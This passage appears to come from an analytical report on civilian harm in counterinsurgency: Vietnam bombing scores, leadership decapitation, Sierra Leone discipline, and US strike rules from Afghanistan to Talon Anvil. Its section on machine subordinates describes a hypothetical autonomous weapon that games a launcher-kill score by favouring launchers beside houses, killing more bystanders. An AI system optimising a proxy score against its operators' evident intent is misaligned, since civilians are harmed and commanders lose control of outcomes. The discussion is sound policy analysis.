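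He illustrates this with two periods of the German occupation of Greece. In October 1941, after a small, newly formed partisan group killed some German soldiers, troops burned the northern villages of Ano and Kato Kerdilia and shot all 207 male inhabitants. Men from nearby villages then set up watch posts to keep the partisans out, and caught a few and handed them over. Resistance in the area faded that winter. By 1943 and 1944 the partisans were much stronger. They protected some civilians and punished others for working with the Germans, and reprisals no longer had the same effect.

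The most careful evidence that heavy bombing of populated areas backfires comes from Vietnam. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, matched records of almost every load of bombs dropped on South Vietnam with repeated ratings of who controlled more than 10,000 hamlets. They count this bombing as indiscriminate because, whatever the crews intended, aircraft of the time could not pick out individuals in places where civilians were known to live. Hamlets bombed more often by American and South Vietnamese aircraft came more firmly under Viet Cong control over the following months.

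Air forces tend to bomb places where the enemy is already gaining ground, which makes the effect of the bombing hard to isolate. Kocher and colleagues tried several ways around this, including comparing bombed hamlets with similar ones that were not bombed. They also used Viet Cong strength in July and August 1969 to predict which hamlets would be bombed in September, and then looked at control in the autumn. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, object to this last method. It works only if Viet Cong strength in the summer affected control in the autumn solely through the bombing, and a hamlet full of insurgents in August would probably still have had many in October without it.

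### The hamlet scores that guided the bombers

Dell and Querubin found a better comparison in an early computer system for choosing targets. An algorithm combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy into a single security score between 1 and 5. The computer calculated the score as a decimal but printed it rounded to the nearest whole number. Air force planners used the printed score, along with other information such as enemy movements and the position of friendly troops, to assign the week's planned bombing missions.

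A hamlet that scored 3.49 would therefore appear as a 3 and one that scored 3.51 as a 4, though the two were nearly identical. Hamlets just below a rounding threshold were significantly more likely to be bombed. Because they otherwise differed little from hamlets just above it, Dell and Querubin could treat the extra bombing as almost random. They checked that hamlets on both sides of the thresholds had been similar beforehand and found no sign that officers systematically used the scores to allocate ground troops or other resources. During a trial run in 1969, when the computer produced scores but nobody sent them to planners, falling below a threshold made no difference.

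They then estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no bombing to the average amount. The probability that its village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad rose by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38% across the sample. The probability that the Viet Cong's political organization was active there rose by 25 points, and that of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians rose by 9 points. The government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes, access to primary school fell by 16 points, and participation in non-communist civic groups fell by 13 points.

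These effects are large and include the growth of local guerrilla squads, so they do not come only from insurgents moving in from elsewhere. They apply only to hamlets near a rounding threshold, where the printed score could change whether planners bombed them. Bombing might have had different effects in hamlets that planners would have bombed, or spared, whatever the score.

The same study compares hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army ran one region and relied on heavy firepower. The Marines ran the other, where they placed soldiers in villages and paid more attention to development projects. Hamlets just inside the Marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks, and people there thought better of the United States and the South Vietnamese government. Dell and Querubin acknowledge that other differences between the two services may have contributed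 to these results.

### Iraq, Afghanistan and Chechnya

The evidence from later wars is less uniform. In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro used detailed records of violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 and found that insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. They think civilians punished whichever side had hurt them by informing on it or withholding information from it. The reaction varied with local politics and did not appear against insurgents in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, or against the coalition in mixed areas.

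The timing may vary too. An earlier study by Condra and other colleagues, which Dell and Querubin summarize, found that insurgent violence increased in Afghanistan but not in Iraq between six weeks and six months after counterinsurgents killed civilians. The Iraqi reaction may therefore have been short-lived, which would fit an explanation based on tips to the authorities better than one based on lasting anger.

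Jason Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya suggests the opposite. Russian artillery crews there often fired at random intervals, and many of the soldiers were drunk, so Lyall argues that which villages they hit was close to random. He compared changes in insurgent attacks from shelled villages with changes in attacks from similar villages that were not shelled. According to Dell and Querubin, attacks from the shelled villages fell substantially. Kocher and colleagues call Lyall's work extremely careful, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as a statistical accident.

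### Why the findings differ

Lyall counted insurgent attacks, while Kocher and colleagues measured which side had control. An area may have few attacks because the government has won there, or because the insurgents have won and have nobody left to fight. A fall in attacks after shelling is good for soldiers in the short run, but it does not by itself show that the government gained control. This difference in measures cannot explain the whole disagreement between the studies, because bombing in Vietnam increased attacks as well as Viet Cong control.

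The insurgencies also differed. Lyall argues that shelling shows villagers that the insurgents cannot protect them, and gives the village a reason to act together against the insurgents. Acting together would be easier in Chechnya, where the insurgency was local and loosely organized, and an elder might know the fighters and be able to persuade them to go elsewhere. The Viet Cong belonged to a disciplined party with support from outside the village, and villagers had little hope of forcing it out. Kalyvas's account of protection leads to much the same expectation, and the Greek villages also fit it.

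Brandsch (2020), in *Killing Civilians in Civil War*, suggests that researchers have overlooked how indiscriminate violence can benefit its perpetrators by frightening groups other than the one attacked. In November 1941 a German company shot ten randomly chosen men in the Ukrainian village of Baranivka after partisans had killed three Germans there. The survivors may well have hated the Germans more than before. But if the shooting frightened dozens of other villages into refusing to shelter partisans, the German command might still have judged it a success. Brandsch therefore distinguishes arbitrary violence, which follows no visible rule, from violence against a group for what it supposedly did, from which other groups can learn how to avoid the same fate.

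Reprisals could plausibly work this way, but they do not seem to have done so in Vietnam. Dell and Querubin found little sign that bombing one village affected security in others nearby, and any effect also tended to be harmful. Their result does not refute Brandsch in general, because villagers could hardly learn a rule from bombing caused by a rounding error. But it suggests that a command should not expect neighbouring villages to draw the intended lesson.

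Indiscriminate violence seems unlikely to work against an organized enemy with popular support, and the evidence for this from Vietnam is strong. Against a weak or isolated enemy, it has sometimes worked. Most of the studies that Brandsch reviews find that it harms the side that uses it, but some find the opposite. A command that understood this research would have a reason to restrain its troops in many wars, but not where it expected terror to succeed. The research would also matter little to a command that wanted to drive civilians out of an area rather than win their help.

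Even a command that accepts the evidence may fail to act on it. American officers in the 1960s had dozens of official studies warning that bombing villages made enemies. Kalyvas points out that the air force had an interest in believing that bombing worked, and that advisers left after six months or a year, just as they began to understand their districts.

### What carries over to machines

The central idea in Kalyvas's theory is that armies kill individuals when they can identify them, and this should apply whether a villager or a computer identifies them. If software makes individuals easy to identify, punishing a whole village saves much less effort. An army that would otherwise have shelled the village may then strike particular people in it. This is the best reason in the research to hope that AI will make violence more selective in the sense conflict researchers use.

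Making targets easier to identify may also lead to more killing. Kalyvas's contested zone sees fairly little violence because informers fear being denounced in return, but sensors can identify targets without informers. When an army kills a man because of an intercepted phone call, his family has no neighbour to denounce. Machine surveillance could therefore bring selective killing to places where mutual fear used to prevent it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, though the Israeli pattern between 1987 and 2005 is consistent with it.

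Deterrence may not carry over as well to AI targeting. People can avoid selective violence only if they know what behaviour leads to it. Villagers in Greece or Vietnam usually had a fair idea of what would get them killed. If a secret program scores people on their phone contacts and movements, they do not know which calls to avoid. When people around them die for reasons they cannot work out, they may react as they would to random bombing, even if the program is more accurate than any informer. Accuracy would still save innocent lives, but the army would lose much of the political benefit that gives it a reason to be selective.

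Bystander deaths reduce that benefit further. When an air force destroys an apartment block to kill one carefully selected militant, the neighbours' surviving relatives are in much the same position as the families in a bombed hamlet, because nothing they could have done would have kept them safe. The findings on backfire from Vietnam and Iraq are therefore relevant to such strikes, although the weapons have changed.

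The theory applies less to weapons that hunt tanks or radars in a war between regular armies. In such a war, front lines separate the two sides, and soldiers do not depend on villagers to identify the enemy. In his 2012 review, Kalyvas accepts that violence follows a different logic even in civil wars with front lines. Laia Balcells found that in the Spanish Civil War, early killings behind the lines were worst where left and right had been evenly matched at the polls, and that later killings often happened where there had been earlier ones.

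The Vietnamese hamlet scores are the closest of these cases to present decision-support systems, though they rated places and not people. They show how much can depend on a cut-off that matches no real difference between hamlets. They also had a fault that a modern system could easily share. After aircraft bombed a hamlet, its security usually got worse. This lowered its score in the next quarter, which made the hamlet more likely to be bombed again. A planner who saw only the printout would have taken the falling score as evidence that the hamlet was hostile, without knowing that the bombing had helped make it hostile.

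## Local discretion and central control in human forces

A patrol that had just walked through a Vietnamese hamlet knew more about it than the planners who read its score from a printout. A commander might therefore do better to let the patrol decide what to attack, although a patrol that had lost a man to a mine that morning might want to burn the hamlet down.

Commanders face what social scientists call a principal-agent problem. A commander (the principal) has difficulty getting subordinates (the agents) to follow orders when their aims differ from the commander's and the commander cannot fully monitor them. Subordinates who are allowed to choose targets may know more than the commander but may not want the same things.

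### How much rule-breaking cancels out better knowledge

Suppose a headquarters chooses every target in a district from intercepted calls and aerial photographs. It follows its own rules but misidentifies 15% of its targets. A local unit that knows the district would misidentify only 8%. In a share b of its strikes, however, the unit ignores the rules and attacks civilians out of anger or for gain. If the unit chooses the targets, the share of strikes that wrongly hit civilians is

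b + (1 − b)0.08

This equals the headquarters' 15% when b is 0.07/0.92, or about 7.6%, which is roughly one strike in thirteen. If the unit breaks the rules more often than that, delegation does more harm than central selection, even though the unit makes about half as many honest mistakes.

A headquarters might not notice when the unit passed this point, because about 15 of every 100 strikes hit civilians at the threshold, just as before. Between seven and eight of those 15 are deliberate and the rest are mistakes, but the unit will probably describe them all as mistakes. The headquarters therefore has to investigate individual strikes to learn what b is.

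The threshold also depends on how often the headquarters gets targets wrong. If better surveillance cuts its error rate to 10%, delegation does more harm than central control once the unit breaks the rules in more than 2.2% of its strikes. If the headquarters gets 30% of targets wrong, the unit could break the rules in almost a quarter of its strikes and still hit civilians less often than the headquarters would. If a revenge attack kills three times as many civilians as an honest mistake, the original threshold of 7.6% falls to 2.4%.

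### Why subordinates may be more violent than their leaders

Most research on this problem concerns insurgents and terrorist groups. Max Abrahms argues in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015) that lower-ranking members have stronger incentives than leaders to harm civilians. Some hope to win promotion through atrocities. They also have fewer weapons and less money than their leaders, so they attack easier targets. Leaders usually have more experience and are more likely to understand that killing civilians can damage the cause.

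Al-Qaida's leaders had trouble restraining their branches. Intercepted letters show them repeatedly telling affiliated groups to commit less violence against Muslim civilians, and al-Qaida in Iraq ignored orders to stop beheading people. *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink, 2020) recounts these cases and divides a leader's control into the ability to give subordinates orders and the ability to punish those who disobey. Drones made both dangerous in Pakistan's tribal areas, where some leaders gave up their communication devices, stopped going to meetings and lost contact with their fighters for months.

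In *Explaining Terrorism*, Abrahms and Potter compared militant organizations in the Middle East and North Africa to test whether weak leadership leads to attacks on civilians. They found that groups without centralized leadership were more likely to target civilians. A Chicago radio report on Abrahms's research, WBEZ's *A new study on the impact of targeted killings*, said they were twice as likely to do so. In *Explaining Violence Against Civilians*, a 2013 talk on the project, Stam and Potter said the sample contained more than a hundred organizations. They also reported that attacks on civilians were just as common where leaders existed but could not get tactical instructions to the rank and file.

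That last result is relevant to units that lose contact with headquarters, but groups with weak leaders may differ from others in ways that could also explain it, such as their aims or the pressure they are under. Abrahms and Potter therefore also studied groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan after American drone strikes weakened their leadership, and found that the groups' violence became much less selective. In a case study, they argue that the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group, turned to terrorism during the second intifada, the uprising of 2000 to 2005, because pressure on its leaders freed junior members to attack civilians.

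Drone strikes are not random either, since the United States may pursue a group's leaders just when the group is becoming more violent. Rigterink therefore compared strikes that killed a leader with strikes that aimed at one and missed. Whether a strike killed its target seems to have depended mostly on luck, such as whether the leader had already left the building. In data on thirteen groups from 2004 to 2015, she found 45 strikes on people whom an independent Stanford University project recognized as leaders. Fifteen of these strikes killed their target.

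Groups carried out more attacks after a successful strike on their leader than after a miss. Compared with an average of seven attacks a month after a miss, they carried out 48% more in the second month, 70% more in the third and 53% more in the sixth. The differences in the other months were not statistically significant. The effect was stronger in groups that had relied more on central control, as one would expect if the leaders had been restraining their members. Groups also left more attacks unclaimed, perhaps because the new leaders had not wanted those attacks.

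Rigterink's evidence is better on the number of attacks than on the choice of victims. She found that attacks on civilian targets rose, but nearly every attack in her data counts as having a civilian target, so this is almost the same finding as the overall rise. Attacks on private targets, a narrower category, also increased. But so did attacks that the groups claimed, which suggests that some of the violence was revenge or a show of strength. The main result also depends on treating al-Qaida and its branches in Iraq, Yemen and elsewhere as one organization. The effect disappeared when Rigterink counted only attacks by al-Qaida's core and its South Asian branch.

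More attacks need not mean more deaths. *Leadership decapitation*, a thesis on 42,000 attacks by 133 terrorist groups over 46 years, found that groups attacked more often after losing a leader but killed fewer people in each attack. If a group carries out 50% more attacks and each kills a third fewer people, the death toll stays the same. Rigterink found no such fall in victims per attack in Pakistan, so it remains unclear how many lives the leaders' restraint had saved.

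### Discipline in Sierra Leone

Terrorist groups are hidden organizations, and their leaders have unusual trouble reaching their members. The forces in Sierra Leone's civil war, which ended in 2002, operated more openly. They included the national army, the rebel Revolutionary United Front (RUF) and the pro-government Civil Defense Forces (CDF) militia. For *Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War*, Humphreys and Weinstein (2006) surveyed 1,043 former fighters from all five of the war's factions in the summer of 2003. They grouped fighters who had served with the same faction in the same area at the same time, so they could compare units within a faction as well as whole factions.

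Because a war crimes tribunal was starting work, the researchers did not ask fighters whom they had killed. Instead, they asked how each fighter's unit obtained food and whether anyone would have been punished for robbing, raping or mutilating a civilian, and combined the answers into an index of abuse from 0 to 1. They measured discipline by asking whether a fighter would have been punished for offences within the unit, such as being drunk in combat or stealing from a comrade.

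Discipline predicted abuse better than anything else Humphreys and Weinstein measured. In one of their main models, which accounted for poverty, ethnicity and control of territory, a unit one standard deviation more disciplined than average scored about 0.16 lower on the abuse index, a large difference given that the average score was 0.22. Ethnically mixed units and units that had recruited people with promises of money or diamonds tended to be more abusive. The same patterns mostly appeared in comparisons of units within the same faction, so the contrast between a brutal RUF and a milder CDF does not explain them.

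The two main measures are uncomfortably similar, however. A fighter who remembers that his officers punished nobody will probably say so about thefts from civilians and thefts from comrades alike. Humphreys and Weinstein checked this by removing every question about punishment from the abuse index. Discipline still predicted abuse, but its coefficient was less than half as large. (The two indexes are not strictly comparable, so the real drop may be smaller.)

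Their index also measures what units allowed, not how many civilians they harmed. Permissive units may have harmed more civilians, since their fighters were more likely to say that their unit had attacked unarmed villages. But fewer than 8% of fighters admitted to such attacks, even though villages were a major target in the war.

The survey had no question about who chose the targets, which is the bigger limitation when comparing local and central targeting. A platoon can choose its own targets and still punish theft by its members. The results from Sierra Leone therefore support close supervision of fighters, which a local officer can provide, more clearly than they support target selection by a distant headquarters.

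### Soldiers who spend too long among civilians

Israeli soldiers in the second intifada served in a regular army with lawyers, courts and a working chain of command. Devorah Manekin's *Violence Against Civilians in the Second Intifada* focuses on what she calls opportunistic violence, which superiors neither planned nor authorized. Among the combat soldiers in her sample, this violence was strongly associated with how long they had been deployed among civilians. She argues that long deployments wear away social and moral norms.

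If she is right, b in the example above changes over time. A unit might break the rules in 3% of its strikes when it arrives and in 10% a year later, when it also knows the district best. A commander who had delegated because of the unit's early record would then be doing more harm than good. But the association could have other causes. The army may have kept soldiers longest in the most violent places, and soldiers who served longer had more chances to take part in abuse.

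In *Regular Soldiers, Irregular War*, Manekin uses interviews and a survey of former combatants to explain differences in soldiers' behaviour mainly by how well the army controlled them, especially within the small unit. A lieutenant at a checkpoint can stop a soldier who is hitting a man, while a general can only issue an order about it. Like the Sierra Leone survey, her book supports the view that the officer who matters most for restraint is often a local one.

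Officers can punish abuses only if they find out what happened. Amelia Hoover Green's *The Commander's Dilemma* (2018) starts from the fact that armed groups must train people to kill and then rely on them not to kill when nobody is watching. She argues that political education can help, because fighters who understand what the violence is for may restrain themselves without supervision. Her main case is El Salvador's civil war, in which the left-wing guerrillas put much effort into political education and killed far fewer civilians than the government's forces. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of education, because government commanders intended some of the killings by their forces.

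### When commanders want civilians dead

The case for central control depends on the commander being more restrained than the troops. Humphreys and Weinstein acknowledge this limit on their own theory, in which they assume that abuse benefits the individual fighter and harms the group, as looting does. The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues that political and military leaders use mass killing deliberately to achieve their aims, and where he is right, discipline makes the killing more thorough.

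In a statistical study of wars from 1945 to 2000, Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay found that mass killing was much more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, especially when the guerrillas had strong support among civilians. They explain this as strategy, since an army that cannot catch guerrillas may attack the people who feed and hide them. An undisciplined army might also attack these people, but would find it hard to keep up a campaign on that scale for years without orders.

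In *Violence and Restraint in Civil War*, Jessica Stanton examined how governments and rebels treated civilians in every civil war between 1989 and 2010. She looked for massacres, the burning of homes or crops, the deliberate bombing of civilian targets and forced expulsion, and found that 49% of governments and 42% of 103 rebel groups used none of these. She regards restraint as a choice that takes work, since an army has to plan operations around civilians, train soldiers to recognize them and discipline those who abuse them. Many leaders choose it because they want support at home or from foreign governments.

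Some of her cases distinguish ordered massacres from those committed by troops out of control, which the percentages alone cannot do. In June 1993 Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), announced at a press conference that his group would attack economic and tourist targets throughout Turkey. Less than three weeks later, PKK members carried out his threat by bombing two hotels and a shopping area in Antalya, wounding 26 civilians.

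Central control seems to have produced both the terror and much of the later restraint in the Indonesian province of Aceh, where the orders changed during the war. Under the dictator Suharto, government troops shot civilians at close range and left the bodies in public as a warning. After he fell in 1998, the new civilian leaders tried to rein in the army and negotiate, and Stanton describes a dramatic change in strategy.

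The RUF provides evidence for both sides. Humphreys and Weinstein found that its less disciplined units were more abusive. Human Rights Watch's *Regional Warriors and Human Rights Abuses*, based on interviews with men who had fought in several West African wars, likewise found that command and discipline strongly affected how often fighters committed abuses. But it also concluded that the RUF and Liberian forces that attacked civilians in Guinea in 2000 and 2001 were following clear orders from the highest level. Leaders did not order looting, but they allowed it.

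A second formula shows how these findings fit together. Let d be the share of strikes in which troops do what the commander wants, a the share of those strikes that wrongly hit civilians, and u the share that do so when troops follow their own wishes. The overall share is

da + (1 − d)u

More control, meaning a higher d, reduces harm to civilians only if a, the share of strikes that hit civilians under the commander's orders, is smaller than u, the share when troops are left to themselves. Suppose u is 20%. If a is 5%, raising d from 50% to 90% cuts the overall share from 12.5% to 6.5%. If a is 40%, the same increase in d raises the overall share from 30% to 38%.

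Abrahms accepts that leaders do not always restrain their followers. In Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), he calls Islamic State unusual because it is "maximally extreme", and thinks killing its leaders is effective for that reason. State commanders also vary in how much they restrain their forces. The order of 7 October 2023 that let Israeli officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike came from the high command, and a perfectly obedient air force would have carried it out.

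### Do local militias choose their victims better?

Kalyvas's theory implies that local fighters should be better than outsiders at telling insurgents from other people, because an armed force needs names to kill selectively and local people have them. A militiaman may recognize a man at the market as a cousin from the next valley, while an outside soldier or an analyst with a photograph sees only an unfamiliar man of fighting age.

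The CDF seems at first to support this. Its fighters were tied to existing communities and often served near home, and it was much less abusive than the RUF. On the abuse index, its average score ranged from about 0.03 to 0.09 across districts, while the RUF's ranged from 0.27 to 0.56. Across all factions, units made up entirely of locals scored about 0.2 lower than units made up entirely of outsiders.

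But when Humphreys and Weinstein compared units in the same faction and took account of discipline and recruitment, neither serving at home nor sharing an ethnic group with local civilians made a detectable difference to how units behaved. The CDF may have behaved better because of how it recruited and ran its units rather than because they were local. The statistics cannot rule out that local ties helped indirectly, by making it easier to build disciplined units.

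The survey also does not show whether local fighters identify their enemies more accurately. It measured how units treated civilians in general and did not separate selective from indiscriminate violence, so a militia could treat most villagers well and still kill the wrong suspects.

Local fighters also have private quarrels, like those that lead some villagers to denounce their neighbours falsely. In the worked example, the unit's 8% error rate and its rate of rule-breaking may therefore both result from its fighters being local. Bringing in troops from elsewhere, who would have no grudges to settle, would lower b but raise the number of honest mistakes.

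A headquarters could try to use local knowledge while limiting its abuse by letting the militia propose names but requiring independent evidence, such as an intercepted call, before anyone attacks. The militia could then no longer use the attacks to kill over a grudge unless the other evidence happened to implicate the victim too. The check would take time, and it would do little good if the headquarters approved whatever names it received.

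### When the subordinate is a machine

Like a local unit, an autonomous weapon may have a more current view of the target than headquarters does, particularly when the enemy has jammed communications. If its sensors are good, its error rate could be lower than that of a headquarters relying on day-old photographs. As Arkin argues, it also does not act out of revenge. It gains nothing from loot or promotion, and a long deployment does not make it behave less morally.

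Many of the abuses in these studies are therefore ones that a weapon such as a loitering missile does not commit. The Sierra Leone index largely measures stolen food, rape and mutilation, so the effect of discipline on fighters there is a poor guide to how much central control of weapons would reduce civilian harm.

A machine can still depart from what its commander wants, because somebody has to turn the commander's wishes into instructions. Suppose a commander wants to stop rocket attacks, and engineers train a weapon by scoring it on how many launchers it destroys. Launchers parked beside houses stay still for longer than launchers on the road, so the trained system selects those more often. It hits only real launchers and breaks no written rule, but it kills more bystanders than the commander intended. A sergeant with the same orders would probably have understood that the commander preferred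 to hit launchers in the open.

People also misread vague goals. Manekin uses the term "entrepreneurial violence" for violence that soldiers start on their own to advance the organization's aims when leaders are ambiguous about what they want. For example, soldiers told only to keep a road safe might start shooting at any car that comes near. This is the closest human parallel to a badly specified goal in an AI weapon, but the remedy differs. An officer can correct the soldiers by telling them what he meant, and they can ask him if they are unsure. With the weapon, engineers must notice what they left out, usually before launch, and rewrite the score or the limits.

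The cause of the departure makes no difference to the arithmetic. If a weapon misidentifies 8% of its targets and a faulty instruction sends it after civilians in another 7.6% of strikes, it does as much harm as the headquarters that gets 15% wrong. The launcher example would not count in this sum, because its victims are bystanders. The cause does affect what a commander can do about the departure. Fear of punishment may restrain a fighter but has no effect on a weapon, which an army can instead test, correct or stop using.

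A military can punish the people responsible for an AI weapon, and they still have motives of their own. An officer who wants revenge, or who has to produce a certain number of targets by evening, can lower the score at which the software treats someone as a match. Some Israeli units reportedly accepted an entry in Lavender as sufficient proof, while others demanded more. Machine selection therefore moves part of the principal-agent problem from the soldier who shoots to the people who choose the settings. That could make supervision easier, because software can record every change to a setting, whereas nobody records most of what happens at a checkpoint. But a senior officer has to read the record and be willing to act on it.

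A more serious difference is that soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, or pretend to carry it out while letting people escape. A machine can do neither unless its makers have built in a limit that the person giving the order cannot remove. In the second formula, replacing soldiers with a machine that works as intended brings d close to 100%, so the share of strikes that hit civilians approaches whatever the commander is willing to accept. This would make civilians safer under a careful commander, but under one like Suharto they would lose any protection that soldiers' disobedience had given them.

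It is hard to say how much soldiers' ability to refuse orders protects civilians. Soldiers have carried out orders to kill civilians in many wars, and United Nations investigators found that Sudanese forces and allied militias attacked civilians throughout Darfur. But a government planning such a campaign must still find enough people willing to take part. With autonomous weapons it would need far fewer, and would have little reason to buy weapons that could reject orders to attack civilians.

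Machines also differ from soldiers in how their faults spread. One platoon may be vengeful while the next is careful, and a commander who discovers the bad platoon can relieve it and keep the others in the field. Weapons that run the same software will all make the same mistake in the same conditions. Once the fault is found, one correction can fix every weapon, whereas no army can correct all its platoons at once. Until the correction is made, the commander may have to withdraw all the weapons, or may decide in the middle of a battle to keep using them.

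## What happened when strike rules were tightened or loosened

General Stanley McChrystal took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, in June 2009. On 2 July he issued a revised tactical directive that ordered leaders at every level to limit air strikes and other heavy fire where civilians might be hurt. The United States later changed its strike rules in Afghanistan again, and then in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Each change offers some evidence on whether rules of engagement reduce civilian deaths, but that evidence is limited because the fighting changed along with the rules.

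### Afghanistan, 2009 to 2012

Most of the directive is still secret. *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (Felter and Shapiro, 2017) quotes the published parts, in which McChrystal told leaders to "scrutinize and limit" air support against residential compounds and to weigh what a strike would gain against the civilians it might kill. The published text sets no numerical ceiling like the one Israel used in 2023. McChrystal wrote that he could not prescribe the right amount of force for every situation and expected his troops to follow his intent. He accepted that restraint would put them at greater risk, but they kept the right to defend themselves.

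Officers therefore had to interpret the directive, and some applied it strictly. In one case, a Ranger platoon came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one of its men was badly wounded. The walls were too thick for the platoon's own weapons, so it asked for a missile from a helicopter overhead. Its superiors refused and ordered it to withdraw.

Several bodies could check what the troops had done. ISAF had a cell that tracked civilian casualties, the United Nations kept its own count, and the Afghan president could order an inquiry. A Ranger commander told Felter and Shapiro that his men complied largely because they feared getting their task force shut down. Inquiries into the same raid sometimes reached different conclusions. After a 2010 raid in Ghazni province, the Rangers' inquiry found that bullets had passed through a gunman and hit a woman behind him whom the Rangers could not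 see. An Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that the Americans had killed several women and children without provocation and that no Taliban had been there.

The UN attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan and international forces in 2008 and 596 in 2009, a fall of 28%. Deaths from air strikes fell from 552 to 359, and then to 171 in 2010. Felter and Shapiro report falls of the same size, 28% and more than a third, for the year after McChrystal's directive. If they took these from the UN's calendar-year figures, their "year after" includes the half of 2009 that passed before he issued it.

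The other measure is civilian casualties per combat incident, which accounts for the amount of fighting. ISAF killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per incident before the directive and 0.02 afterwards. The number of incidents rose that summer, but this probably doesn't explain the drop. If most of the extra incidents had been small, the insurgents' ratio should have fallen too, but it stayed at about 0.15.

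The timing is harder to explain, because ISAF's ratio started falling in late May, before McChrystal took command and more than a month before he signed the directive. Felter and Shapiro credit the command's new emphasis on civilian deaths, which may have reached the troops before the directive did. An American air strike in Farah province had killed dozens of civilians in early May, and the ratio might have fallen after such an exceptional event regardless of what commanders said. Felter had led the ISAF team that promoted restraint, so he was not a neutral observer.

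Between 2008 and 2009, civilian deaths caused by Afghan and international forces fell by 232, but the UN's count of all civilian deaths rose by 294, to 2,412. Insurgents caused most of them. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower probably contributed to the rise, because they protected the Taliban as well as civilians. A strike rule can therefore reduce the civilian deaths caused by the forces that follow it and still leave civilians less safe overall, if enemy fighters who survive because of the rule kill more of them.

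General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and revised the directive. He made protecting soldiers and protecting civilians equal duties, and he forbade subordinate commanders to add restrictions. That ban suggests that some officers had been applying stricter rules than McChrystal had written. Civilian deaths did not rise again under the softer wording. *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that reforms under four successive commanders had cut the civilian deaths ISAF caused by 69% by 2012. It attributes the drop to leadership, training, and the collection and analysis of data on each incident.

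### Afghanistan after 2017

After ISAF's mission ended in 2014, American aircraft could generally attack Taliban fighters only when those fighters were close to American or Afghan troops. In October 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis told senators that he had removed this requirement. He also placed advisers with smaller Afghan units, so more units could call in American aircraft.

American aircraft released 1,337 weapons over Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019, according to the US Air Force. The UN counted 250 civilian deaths from all air strikes in 2016, 295 in 2017, 536 in 2018 and 700 in 2019. The growing Afghan air force caused some of these deaths. Neta Crawford, a political scientist, calculated that civilian deaths from international air strikes rose by about 330% between 2016 and 2019.

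The number of weapons rose even faster, by about 455%, so civilian deaths per weapon fell by roughly a fifth. On these figures, the looser rule let the air force drop many more bombs without making each one more dangerous to civilians.

Bombing also increased because the Taliban held more territory than before and the United States was using air power to push them towards a peace deal. Removing the proximity requirement made that policy possible, but a president who wanted fewer strikes could have kept the looser rule and rarely used it. The military investigated its own strikes and acknowledged far fewer deaths than the UN counted.

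### Strike authority at Mosul

In December 2016, as Iraqi forces fought their way into Mosul, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who commanded the American-led coalition against Islamic State, lowered the rank at which officers could approve air strikes. This let more officers near the front approve strikes without going through a headquarters in Baghdad, but they were still supposed to take the same precautions as before.

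Townsend defended a fast campaign on humanitarian grounds, saying in March 2017 that the best way to end the suffering was to "win in Mosul and win in Raqqa and do it fast". Defense One's *Protecting Civilians Still Matters in Great-Power Conflict* (2019) contrasts this reasoning with the approach in Afghanistan, where commanders had treated each civilian life as important to winning. Townsend's argument could be correct if Islamic State would have killed more people during a slower siege. But it can justify nearly any strike that speeds up the advance, and nobody can check it afterwards because the slower siege never took place.

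On 17 March 2017 an American aircraft dropped a 500-pound bomb on a house in western Mosul to kill two snipers on the roof. More than 100 civilians sheltering inside died. American investigators concluded that the officers who approved the strike did not know about the civilians, and that explosives stored by Islamic State had brought the building down. A stricter casualty threshold would not have prevented the strike, because the officers expected almost no civilian deaths. A senior officer in Baghdad with the same information would probably have approved it too, though a slower process might have left time to find out who was in the house.

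Civilian deaths rose sharply that spring, but the change in strike authority coincided with the fighting's move across the river into the narrow streets of the west, where Islamic State stopped residents from leaving. Iraqi units had also lost many men in the east and relied more on bombs and artillery. These changes make it impossible to isolate the effect of delegation. Thousands of civilians died in the battle, but the total is uncertain, and Airwars notes that there is no official death toll.

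### Talon Anvil

In Syria, a secret American strike cell found a way around the rules that remained. The New York Times described the cell, called Talon Anvil, in December 2021, based mainly on accounts from former military and intelligence personnel. Soldiers from the Army's Delta Force ran it between 2014 and 2019, sometimes with fewer than 20 people, and directed much of the bombing of Islamic State. Townsend had let commanders on the scene approve strikes. In practice, the senior enlisted soldier on shift at Talon Anvil, usually a sergeant, made the decision.

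An offensive strike still required the cell to gather intelligence and look for civilians, which took time. The rules were much looser for strikes in defence of friendly forces in immediate danger. Former members told the Times that from early 2017 the cell described nearly every strike as self-defence, even when the target was miles from any fighting. Friendly forces included the Syrian militias that fought alongside the Americans, so a soldier could present almost any armed man in the region as a threat to them.

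The label also made the strikes hard to review. According to the Times, the cell sometimes had drone cameras turned away just before impact, which left investigators with little to examine. Some pilots refused to drop bombs because they thought the targets were civilians, and officers outside the cell complained. Larry Lewis, the CNA analyst, said the cell killed civilians at about ten times the rate he had seen in similar operations in Afghanistan. Fighting in Syrian towns could explain part of that gap, but it does not explain the misuse of the self-defence rule.

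If the account is accurate, the written rules had almost no effect on how the cell worked. An exception meant for emergencies became the normal procedure, and the people who benefited from it also decided when it applied. Their commanders could have noticed this without watching any video, by asking why such a large share of the strikes were defensive.

### Raqqa

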